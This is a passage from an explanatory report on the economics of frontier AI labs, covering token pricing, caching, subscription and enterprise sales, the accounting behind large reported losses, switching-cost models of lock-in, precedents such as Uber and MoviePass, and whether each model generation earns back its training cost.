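# Business models of frontier AI labs: selling at a loss, token pricing, and whether prices can rise once customers depend on the product

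## How frontier AI labs earn and spend money

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models and sells access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Their main products are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text, code or instructions for other software. People use them through chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude. Businesses also connect the models to their own software, and programmers use them as coding agents, which write and test code over many steps with little supervision.

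Frontier AI labs charge for access to their models much as other software firms do, by subscription or by use, but their costs are different. An additional user costs the maker of a word processor almost nothing, while every question to a language model occupies expensive chips for as long as the answer takes. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, as distinct from training, the long computation that produces the model.

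### Tokens and the bill for a coding session

Labs measure and bill model use in tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and the usual rule of thumb is four English characters per token. *NatureBench* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the cost of coding agents' work.

The API price is the list price per million tokens that developers and firms pay to call a model from their own software. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. The rate depends on the type of token. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model produces, including any reasoning it generates before the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply the number of tokens of each type by the rate for that type and add up the results. Output costs more than input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally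 available model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Agents also use many cached tokens. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it resends the whole conversation each time. For a coding agent, this includes the instructions, the files opened so far and the result of every test. The lab can store the results of processing this text in a cache and load them on later calls instead of processing it again. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time a later call loads it.

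*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 sessions by 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its totals work out to an average of about 550,000 new input tokens, 12.3 million cached tokens and 44,000 output tokens per session. The table applies current list prices to that average session, assuming the lab caches all the new input. Claude Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's cheaper model for everyday coding, and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's most capable model. The Astra rates come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

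| | Tokens | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input, stored in the cache | 550,000 | $2.75 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Cached input | 12,300,000 | $2.46 | $2.46 | $4.92 |
| Output | 44,000 | $0.88 | $1.76 | $1.76 |
| Total | | $6.09 | $9.72 | $12.18 |

(OpenAI charges higher rates for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, which would add something to the last column.)

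Without a cache, the Fable 5.2 session would cost about $105. Caching also saved money at the firm in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), where it cut the API bill for coding agents by 88.6%.

The average cost is a poor guide to any one session, though. At mid-2026 prices, Zhu and colleagues put the mean cost of a session at $9.70 and the median at $0.61, while the most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178. Anthropic's example of an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, which is close to the median but far below a heavy user's bill.

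The table also holds the number of tokens fixed, but in practice it varies between models and between runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the same 500 programming problems and found that two, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Buyers therefore have to compare the cost per task, the total bill for completing a piece of work, which is hard to know in advance. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low.

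### Ways of selling

Paying by the token suits firms that build products on a model. The price depends on how long the customer will wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve the list price for work they can process in batches and double it for faster service.

A subscription is a flat monthly fee for using a model up to limits that the lab sets. It shifts uncertainty about cost from the customer to the lab. A subscriber who opens the app twice a week costs the lab very little, while one who runs coding agents all day may use tokens that would cost far more than the monthly fee at the API price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, subscribers to the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans can use that model. Yotta Labs (2026) describes OpenAI selling its best models in a similar way, with weekly or monthly message caps in some plans.

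A subscriber who pays less than the API price gets a discount, but not necessarily a subsidy. A subsidy is a price below marginal cost, which is what it costs the lab to serve one more token or customer. The API price may include a profit, so a subscriber can pay much less than that and still cover the lab's marginal cost.

Large organisations negotiate enterprise contracts, which may include volume discounts and special terms on security or on where the lab processes their data. Anthropic has 11,900 enterprise customers that each bring in over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

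Many firms buy models through the cloud company that already rents them computers and storage, so that everything arrives on one bill. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan adds, and all three also compete with it for users. The cloud company handles the billing and, in some arrangements, also runs the model; in others, Anthropic runs it. The list price is usually the same for the customer. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives the same worldwide rates for its own API and the three clouds. Customers cannot tell from the list price how much of the money the cloud company keeps.

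Finally, the labs offer limited free use. Serving free users costs money, which a lab can earn back only if some of them later subscribe or if it shows them advertisements, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in 2026.

### Costs, margins and losses

Inference costs rise and fall with use, while training and research costs stay the same however many people use the model. A lab pays for its researchers, failed experiments and the chips that train a new model before that model has any customers. It also pays for sales staff, lawyers and offices, as any company does. Labs have few employees relative to their revenue. Anthropic, for example, had 5,300 at the end of September 2026, and its largest expense is computing capacity. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so how a lab divides its costs between the two depends partly on its accounting.

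An invented lab shows how these costs turn into the various kinds of profit and loss.

| One year, invented lab | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 |
| Inference for customers | −40 |
| Gross profit | 60 |
| Training and research | −55 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | −20 |
| Operating loss | −15 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −85 |
| Net loss | −100 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 60%. Subtracting the other costs of running the company gives the operating profit or, in this case, an operating loss. The net loss also includes items from outside operations, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes.

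Cash burn is the money that leaves the bank. Suppose the lab paid $5 million of its salaries in shares and bought $10 million of servers in the last week of the year. Neither the shares nor the change in the value of its notes used any cash. The lab did pay cash for the servers, but their cost will enter the income statement only gradually, as they wear out. The cash burn comes to $20 million, a fifth of the net loss.

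Run rate is recent revenue scaled to a full year. If a lab took in $15 million in December, its run rate is $180 million, even if its revenue for the whole year was only $100 million. Growing companies like to quote this figure, but it is a reliable guide to the coming year's revenue only if December's customers stay.

The invented lab makes $60 million a year on its existing customers, and without its spending on training and research it would show a healthy operating profit. But if it stopped training, its model would soon be outdated. An outsider cannot tell from the accounts how long customers would then stay, and so cannot tell whether the lab is in trouble.

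### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first six months of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Nolan calls it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Yet $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of the company's convertible notes.

A convertible note is debt that can turn into shares, as EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) explains. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through notes that can turn into 10 million shares. If the shares rise to $500 each, the notes are worth about $5 billion. A company that records its notes at their current value must then report the $4 billion increase in what it owes as a loss, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's reported loss grew in this way as its value rose steeply in these months; a funding round in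 May put it at $965 billion, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it listed its shares. The other shareholders bear the real loss, because they own a smaller part of the company once the notes turn into shares.

Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million under standard accounting, less than 1% of its $80.7 billion net loss. The rest came from items outside operations, so the net loss is almost useless as evidence on whether Anthropic sells its tokens too cheaply. Anthropic also reports a $1.6 billion profit on an adjusted measure that excludes the shares it gives to employees and its non-cash donations to charity. That measure is generous, since employees who received no shares would presumably want more salary. In cash terms, operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used, and Tully puts the surplus after capital spending at about $3.45 billion. However, Anthropic has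 also signed long contracts for computing capacity, and most of the payments are still to come.

### The main sellers in December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering before fees. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, so some of Anthropic's suppliers now own part of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a listed company it must also publish regular accounts, which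 is why much of the hard evidence about the economics of frontier labs concerns Anthropic.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and Codex, is still private, and outsiders know its finances mainly from its announcements and from leaks. By its own account, most of its sales are now to businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list prices for input and output as Claude Fable 5.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, shows those prices on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds too.

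Google can fund its Gemini models from search advertising and its other businesses for as long as it likes. It also rents computing capacity to other labs and resells Claude, so it earns some money even when a customer prefers a competitor's model. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026. In both cases, the AI business's results are part of a larger company's, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the models cover their costs.

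Some labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, so any firm can run the model or sell access to it. Many of the strongest are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. The maker of an open-weight model can charge for its own API, but it has to compete with every other company that offers the same model. Customers can also run the model themselves. The firm in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* ran its agents on Claude through the API for one period and on GLM, hosted on its own machines, for another.

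Frontier labs may be selling at a loss to attract customers who will pay more later, investing money from sales that already cover their costs, or taking losses that competition will prevent them from ever recovering. Which of these is true depends largely on whether a lab can raise prices once customers depend on its product.

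## The case that low prices now buy higher prices later

A company that builds its software around one lab's model does work that it would have to repeat if it switched to another lab. Its engineers adjust their prompts and tests to the model, its security staff vet the supplier, and its programmers get used to the tools. The switching cost is the money and time the company would spend on moving, plus the risk it would take. A lab can charge more than its rivals and still keep customers who face a high switching cost. It may therefore sell cheaply at first, even at a loss, to win customers who will be worth more later.

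Paul Klemperer, an economist at Oxford University, published some of the basic models of this strategy in 1987. His *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995) describes how suppliers in markets with switching costs must choose between a low price that wins market share and a high price that earns more from existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), gives the fullest account.

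### The two-period model

The simplest model has two identical suppliers, one customer and two periods, say two years. The customer buys one unit a year and would pay more than any of the prices below rather than go without. Neither supplier can commit in the first year to a price for the second. The model needs three quantities:

- c is the marginal cost of a unit.
- s is the customer's switching cost.
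- d is the discount factor, the value in the first year of a dollar received in the second.

It is easiest to start from the end. In the second year the customer already has a supplier. The other supplier will go as low as c to win the business, but the customer would also have to bear the switching cost, so the rival's best offer really costs c + s. The current supplier can charge just under that and keep the customer:

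second-year price = c + s

This leaves a profit of s. In the first year neither supplier has the customer yet, and both know that the winner will earn s a year later, which is worth d·s today. Each is willing to lose up to that much on the first sale. If one of them asks for a price that would leave a profit over the two years, the other undercuts it, and this continues until the profit is gone:

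(first-year price − c) + d·s = 0

first-year price = c − d·s

Suppose a unit costs $100 to supply, switching costs $30, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The customer pays $73 in the first year and $130 in the second. The supplier loses $27 and then makes $30, which is worth $27 in first-year money, so it breaks even. The customer pays a total of 73 + 0.9 × 130 = $190, the same as for two units at cost (100 + 0.9 × 100).

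Farrell and Klemperer's version leaves out discounting, so the first price is $70. They see "nothing predatory" in it, although predatory pricing law has its own tests.

This result counts against the expectation that lock-in will make the labs rich. The supplier can charge $130, but it has already spent the profit on winning the customer. To profit over the whole relationship, a lab needs either weaker competition at the start than in the model or a later markup that its rivals did not foresee.

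### Whether switching costs raise prices overall

Farrell and Klemperer think early competition is usually weaker than that. In most of the richer models they survey, switching costs raise suppliers' total profits. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls one reason the "fat-cat" effect. A supplier that has many existing customers and charges everyone the same price loses a lot by cutting that price, because the cut also goes to people who would have paid more. Rivals know that a supplier with more customers will compete less aggressively on price, so they have less reason to fight for every new customer. Buyers are also less tempted by a low price if they expect it to rise later.

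Growth affects the balance as well. In a 1992 model by Beggs and Klemperer, also covered in the survey, old and new customers pay the same price, and that price is lower in markets that grow faster. New customers matter more there, so suppliers invest in winning them. The AI market has grown extremely fast. If the model is a fair guide, the labs have good reason to keep prices low for now and to raise them when growth slows, whether or not anyone planned it that way. (Strictly, the model compares markets with different steady growth rates and does not follow one market as it slows down.)

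Other economists doubt that switching costs generally raise prices. Dube, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, fitted a model to data on packaged groceries and found that prices may fall when buyers have switching costs. Rhodes finds that switching costs tend to make markets more competitive in the long run. Cabral (2012) finds that they increase competition in markets that are already competitive and reduce it further in those that are less so. Cabral counts a market as competitive if the sellers are closely matched or care a great deal about future profits. The frontier labs arguably meet both conditions, in which case their customers' switching costs would mostly lead to bigger discounts now. Evidence from real markets has not settled the question. In a 2005 essay, Klemperer concedes that little of it is convincing and relies instead on a few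 laboratory experiments in which switching costs raised profits.

### The price ceiling

In the two-period model the suppliers have the same costs and sell the same product. If their costs differ, the most that the current supplier can charge is the rival's cost plus the switching cost. Allowing for differences in quality too gives a general formula for the price ceiling, the most a lab can charge before a customer leaves:

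price ceiling = rival's price + value of the lab's better quality + switching cost

The quality term is what the difference in quality between the two models is worth to this customer, and it is negative if the rival's model is better. Both prices should be measured as cost per task.

A customer pays the cost of switching once but pays for the model every month, so to compare the two it has to spread the switching cost over the time it expects to stay with the new supplier. Suppose a software firm could get its work done by a rival lab for $10,000 a month, its current lab's model is worth $1,500 a month more to it, and moving would cost $24,000. If the firm expects to stay with the rival for two years, the move costs $1,000 a month, and the current lab can charge up to $12,500 a month before the firm would do better by leaving. If the firm expects to reconsider after six months because new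 models keep coming out, the move costs $4,000 a month, and the current lab can charge up to $15,500. Rapid progress can therefore make customers less willing to move, since they have less time to recover the cost.

However, the ceiling depends on the kind of switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer pays only once per supplier, from transaction costs, which recur with every move. If most of the $24,000 goes on learning to use the rival's model, a firm that has already done so can switch back and forth almost for free, and its ceiling drops to about $11,500. Buyers who set up two suppliers from the start pay the learning costs early so that they can switch easily later.

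Different evidence bears on each term of the formula. Other labs' list prices and the cost of open-weight models indicate the rival's price. Comparisons of models on real work help to value the quality advantage. The best guide to the switching cost is how often customers change providers and what it costs them when they do.

Price rises are also limited because customers can stay with the lab but use it less, or stop using AI for work that is no longer worth the bill. This can't happen in the two-period model, where the customer always buys one unit.

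### PitchBook and Forrester on the labs

In *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) argues that switching costs will outlast any lead in quality. Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors in private companies, published the note in June, before Anthropic's listing. At the time, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Rolfes estimates that such leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, so a gap of about 11 points would shrink to five or six within a year.

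Rolfes expects the switching cost to last because large firms have built Claude Code into the automated systems that test and release their software, and into their compliance procedures. They would have to redo all of that work if they replaced the model. Rolfes adds that even if open-weight models catch up on benchmarks, they do not come with the integration and support that keep customers who spend over $1 million a year.

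The argument is plausible, but the note has little direct evidence for it. Its main figure is an estimate that Anthropic's net revenue retention is 140%, meaning that a group of customers spends 40% more than it did a year earlier, even after subtracting those who left. That could be because customers are locked in, or because they are free to leave but like the model and the price. We could distinguish these explanations by seeing what customers do after a price rise, or once a rival has clearly overtaken Claude. Rolfes also warns that the figure is too high if Google and Amazon account for a large part of Anthropic's revenue.

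PitchBook's clients have money at stake in companies like Anthropic, and the case for valuing Anthropic at near a trillion dollars depends largely on its customers staying. But the same note includes a scenario in which the company is worth at least 70% less. The note's valuation assumes that shareholders require a 12% return, which implies a discount factor of about 0.89, close to the 0.9 in the example above.

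*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, describes AI use as "still partially subsidized" and predicts that investors in a listed company will not tolerate this for long. Forrester advises buyers to resist long contracts, consider several models and watch closely for changes in prices and packages. It also expects Anthropic to buy its way into other companies' software, so that some firms will end up using Claude without having chosen it. That would make Claude harder to leave, since a firm would have to replace the other software as well.

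Forrester sells advice to the companies it is warning, and the article ends by inviting them to book a session. The article also appeared before Anthropic published its accounts. Forrester acknowledged that nobody had yet seen in detail what AI costs to run at scale, so its claim of a subsidy was partly a guess. According to the theory, its advice is sound, because a buyer with a short contract and a second supplier has a low switching cost. If enough buyers followed it, the labs would have little to gain from selling below cost.

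### Where the model can break down

The two-year model assumes that no cheaper supplier turns up in the second year. Suppose one does, with a cost of $70, while the current supplier's cost is still $100. The ceiling is then $70 + $30 = $100, so the current supplier makes no profit to recover its $27 loss. The same happens if the newcomer's costs are lower because someone else paid to develop the product.

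If both suppliers' costs fall to $70, the current supplier keeps its $30 markup, but the customer pays $100 instead of $130. In an industry where costs fall quickly, a lab could therefore profit from lock-in without raising its price, by cutting it more slowly than its costs fall. So a stable or falling price doesn't prove that customers are free to leave.

The model also has no introductory offers in the second year, because the rival would have no third year in which to earn back the money it lost by selling below cost. Real markets continue beyond two years, and Farrell and Klemperer describe a longer-running model in which new suppliers can enter every year and offer a bargain to anyone who will switch. If f is the probability that a customer is still in the market the following year, new customers pay c − f·d·s and existing customers pay c + (1 − f·d)·s. The table uses the same costs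 as before.

| Version of the model | New customers pay | Existing customers pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | $73.00 | $130.00 |
| Many years, every customer stays in the market | $73.00 | $103.00 |
| Many years, a fifth of customers leave the market each year | $78.40 | $108.40 |

In the second row, a rival always offers $73, so a customer with a switching cost of $30 will pay at most $103. The supplier still loses $27 on the first sale, but it earns back only $3 a year. After ten years, it has recovered less than $18 in first-year money. A lab in that position would need customers to stay for a very long time, and the industry is only a few years old.

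Some customers can also switch suppliers more easily than others. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1997 model by Chen in which two suppliers offer special prices to each other's customers. Customers with low switching costs leave, and both suppliers earn less than they would if they had to charge everyone the same price. Taylor extended the model in 2003 and found that when three or more suppliers sell otherwise identical products, competition for switchers eliminates the expected profit from serving them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already meet the three-supplier condition, though their products are not identical.

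How far this applies depends on how a lab sells. API list prices are the same for old and new customers, so a lab cannot raise them for existing customers without also putting off new ones. An enterprise contract lets the lab charge one customer more, and the lab knows how much that customer already relies on its model. Klemperer expects the pattern of low prices followed by high ones to be clearest in such cases.

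Finally, the model assumes that quality stays constant. If the customer comes to value the rival's product at $20 more than the current supplier's, the most the supplier can charge in the second year falls from $130 to $110. At $30 more, no profit is left. A lab that wants to charge for lock-in therefore has to keep spending on training so that its product doesn't fall behind its rivals'.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers with worse quality as easily as with higher prices. For a lab, this could mean tighter usage limits on the same subscription, slower answers, or a model that is cheaper to run under the same product name. A fixed-price contract gives customers limited protection, because it is hard to specify in advance how good the model must be. Forrester expects something similar from Anthropic after its listing, predicting that the company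 will put Claude Code's cost efficiency ahead of new capabilities in the near term.

### Uber and other precedents

The obvious precedent is Uber, which lost billions of dollars on low prices and then raised them. It was losing about $4.5 billion around 2017, according to *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi*, in the venture-capital newsletter Sourcery. Its operating income turned positive only in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Khosrowshahi reported free cash flow of $9.8 billion for 2025 in *Uber Q4 25 Prepared Remarks*. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on revenue of $14.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That profit was only 2.3% of the total value of its rides and deliveries.

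Fares rose over the same years, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The website Travel Off Path repeats estimates of 92% between 2018 and 2021 and 45% between 2019 and 2022. The pandemic made drivers scarce for part of that time, so the end of cheap rides explains only some of the increase. Better figures exist for recent years. Average fares on Uber and its main American competitor, Lyft, rose 9.6% in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the average Uber ride cost $24.62, 8.8% more than a year earlier, according to data Gridwise collected from drivers' trip records. Part of the increase reflects a shift to premium rides, which grew from 14.0% to 20.1% of Uber trips in two years.

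Part of Uber's extra profit came from drivers rather than passengers. Newser describes a Columbia University study, led by Len Sherman, in which Uber's share of American fares rose from 32% to 42% between 2022 and late 2024, leaving drivers a smaller share. A lab would find this hard to copy because its biggest suppliers are chip and cloud companies, which can bargain much harder than a driver can.

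Uber is also a poor example of lock-in. A passenger can open Lyft's app in a few seconds, so switching takes almost no effort. Uber was able to charge more largely because Lyft charged more too. Lyft's average price rose 6.2% in the year to mid-2026, to $19.83. Uber's was 24% higher, partly because a larger share of its rides are premium. Uber has since given customers a modest reason to stay through Uber One, a paid membership. According to Sourcery, its 50 million members account for half of Uber's bookings. But Uber's history mainly shows that prices can rise after years of losses when there are few competitors and all of them need to make money. Customers can also respond to higher prices by using the services less. In a January 2026 Gridwise survey of 1,000 ride-hailing and delivery customers, 60.4% said they had cut back because of the price.

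Long-distance telephone service provides better evidence that customers will pay more to avoid the trouble of switching. In 1997 more than half of AT&T's 80 million subscriber households were paying its standard long-distance rate, at least 33% more than they could have paid elsewhere. Corporate software buyers may be more like the American government agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 analysis by Greenstein, who found that an agency was likely to buy its next system from its previous supplier, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer that company. The agencies' software and staff training would not easily carry over to another manufacturer's machines.

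MoviePass, an American cinema subscription company, shows what happens without lock-in. In August 2017 it cut its price to $9.95 a month for up to one cinema ticket a day, while paying cinemas the full price for most of those tickets. A subscriber who saw two or three films a month could cost it more than the fee. MoviePass had over three million subscribers by the middle of 2018, but it was running out of cash, and at the end of July it announced a price rise to $14.95. Within about a week it dropped the increase and limited subscribers to three films a month instead. It shut down in September 2019.

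Farrell and Klemperer warn that very low introductory prices can also attract people who will never buy at the full price. MoviePass's offer appealed most to the customers who cost it the most, and they could go back to buying tickets at the box office at any time. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot can leave almost as easily. A bank that has spent a year getting a coding agent through its security reviews is more like the mainframe buyers, so a lab following this strategy would do better to offer its discounts to the bank.

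## The case that the labs are investing, not subsidising

MoviePass lost money on its typical subscriber, so growth made its losses worse. A company can also lose money while profiting from every sale, if it spends more than that profit on expansion. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods or services sold. Amazon's gross margin was 21% in 2001, when it was still making losses, while MoviePass's was −159% in the first half of 2018.

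Lee's example is a chain of coffee shops. Each new shop loses $5,500 in its first month and starts to make money after about a year. The owner opens two more shops at the start of the second year and four at the start of the third. The chain's monthly loss then reaches a record $14,500, even though every shop open for a year is profitable. The losses end once the owner opens new shops more slowly. Defenders of the labs' finances argue that, similarly, tokens already sell for more than they cost to serve and the losses come from training the next, larger model.

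### Profit on inference

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at a dinner in August 2025 that "we're profitable on inference" and that only the cost of training kept the company from making a large profit, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). But in a reporter's account of what seems to be the same dinner, quoted on Hacker News, Altman looked to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, for confirmation, and Lightcap answered, "we're pretty close."

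Seven months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them so much (Fortune, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, 2025). Both statements could be true, since a plan for heavy users can lose money while profits from other customers exceed the loss.

OpenAI's gross margin depends on whether the cost of serving free users is counted. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, collects press reports on the company's finances. OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $8.8 billion on inference, including around $4.5 billion for paying users. Its gross margin was therefore about 66% if only the inference for paying users is counted, and 33% if free users are included.

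Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a July 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that running a model was "already fairly profitable". Chief executives who need to raise billions have a strong incentive to say this, but the prices of open-weight models provide some independent evidence. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that independent hosts charge about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model. These hosts are unlikely to be selling at a loss. The leading labs were charging $2 to $5 for input and $12 to $25 for output, for flagship models that the essay describes as only a little better.

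This comparison works only if the labs' models cost about as much to run as DeepSeek's. One commenter on the essay estimates, partly from rumours about model sizes, that output from the largest frontier models could cost 20 to 100 times as much as DeepSeek's. But the commenter puts the cost of input at around $1 per million tokens, against a list price of $5 for Claude Opus 4.7, and suggests that the margin on output would fall to zero only for requests of about a million tokens. On these rough estimates, the labs would still profit from most calls at list price.

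### Each model as a separate company

Amodei used an invented example in the July interview to explain how a lab can lose more every year while each of its models makes money. The lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023. That model brings in $200 million in 2024, while the lab spends $1 billion on the next one. The second model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on a third. Amodei said the figures were not Anthropic's.

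The first set of accounts treats each model as a company. The revenue in the last row is an extension of Amodei's pattern.

| Model trained in | Training cost ($ million) | Revenue the next year | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The second set covers the whole company year by year. The first three results match the losses Amodei gave on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The last two rows are this report's additions and assume that training costs level off.

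| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($ million) | Training the next model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2024 | 200 | −1,000 | −800 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | −10,000 | −8,000 |
| 2026 | 20,000 | −20,000 | 0 |
| 2027 | 40,000 | −20,000 | 20,000 |

Up to 2025, training costs rise tenfold each year, but a dollar spent on training returns only two dollars a year later. The company therefore breaks even in a year when training costs double, and makes a profit when they grow more slowly. In 2026 and 2027, revenue grows faster than spending on training.

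This can happen without anyone paying a higher price. Amodei expected the price of the best models to stay about the same, and the price of any given level of ability to fall. Altman has also said that OpenAI would become profitable much earlier if it increased its training spending less aggressively, according to Search Engine Journal.

Anthropic's recent growth fits the argument better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on compute, for training and inference together, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year, so it only kept pace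 with the company's compute costs.

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). It made a loss again in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% but spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 75%, based on the ratios Sacra reports. Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on expensive short-term compute.

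### How long a model has to sell

Amodei's 2025 example leaves out the cost of inference. Anthropic's gross margin that year was about 40%, according to Epoch AI. At that margin, the model's $200 million of revenue would leave $80 million, less than the $100 million it cost to train. A model whose revenue is twice its training cost recovers that cost only if the gross margin is at least 50%.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei gave a version that includes the cost of inference. A model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a $2 billion profit. The company still loses $7 billion that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

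Both versions also assume that the model sells for a full year, which it may not. The table shows the result if a model that cost $1 billion to train earns the same amount every month, but a better one replaces it after four months.

| Yearly revenue and gross margin | Months to earn back training | Profit after 12 months | Profit after 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion, no inference cost (2025 example) | 6 | $1.00 billion | −$0.33 billion |
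| $2 billion, 40% margin | 15 | −$0.20 billion | −$0.73 billion |
| $4 billion, 75% margin (2026 example) | 4 | $2.00 billion | $0 |

Even on Amodei's more generous figures, a model that sells for only four months just breaks even. The first shop in Lee's coffee chain keeps selling coffee after the second one opens, but a lab's new model takes most of its predecessor's customers.

### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

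Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tried to work out whether a real generation of models, GPT-5, had earned back its cost. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI does not publish accounts for individual models, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months, including older models.

They estimated inference costs by assuming that these rose in line with revenue over the year. They counted as development costs all of OpenAI's research spending between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August.

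| GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | −4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Research and development before the launch | −5 |
| Result | −3 |

At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about ten months of sales to earn back the $5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues think competition cut GPT-5's time short, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Staff, marketing and office costs would also use up nearly all the gross profit, before OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20%.

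The $5 billion development cost is the weakest number in the calculation. It leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on and includes work that will also benefit later models, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. But GPT-5 would still show a loss under quite different assumptions. A gross margin of 45%, the top of their range, would raise gross profit only to $2.7 billion. Leaving out the cost of free users would raise it to about $4 billion, still short of the $5 billion. When they included GPT-5.2, the next model, the whole series had made about $4 billion in gross profit by early March 2026 and had cost over $7 billion to develop.

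Anthropic's models seem to have done much better. The company spent $4.1 billion on compute for training in 2025 and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If its gross margin was still 40%, it made $6.5 billion of gross profit in those six months, well over the previous year's training bill. Some of that profit came from models trained in 2026, so the comparison overstates the return on the 2025 spending. The profit also depended on an extraordinary rise in sales, and Anthropic will need another such rise to recover the much larger sums it is now spending on training.

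### Training as a running cost

The separate accounts treat training as an investment that a lab could stop making. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. The lab could then charge more than its rivals only if switching costs kept its customers from leaving, so the investment argument would depend on lock-in.

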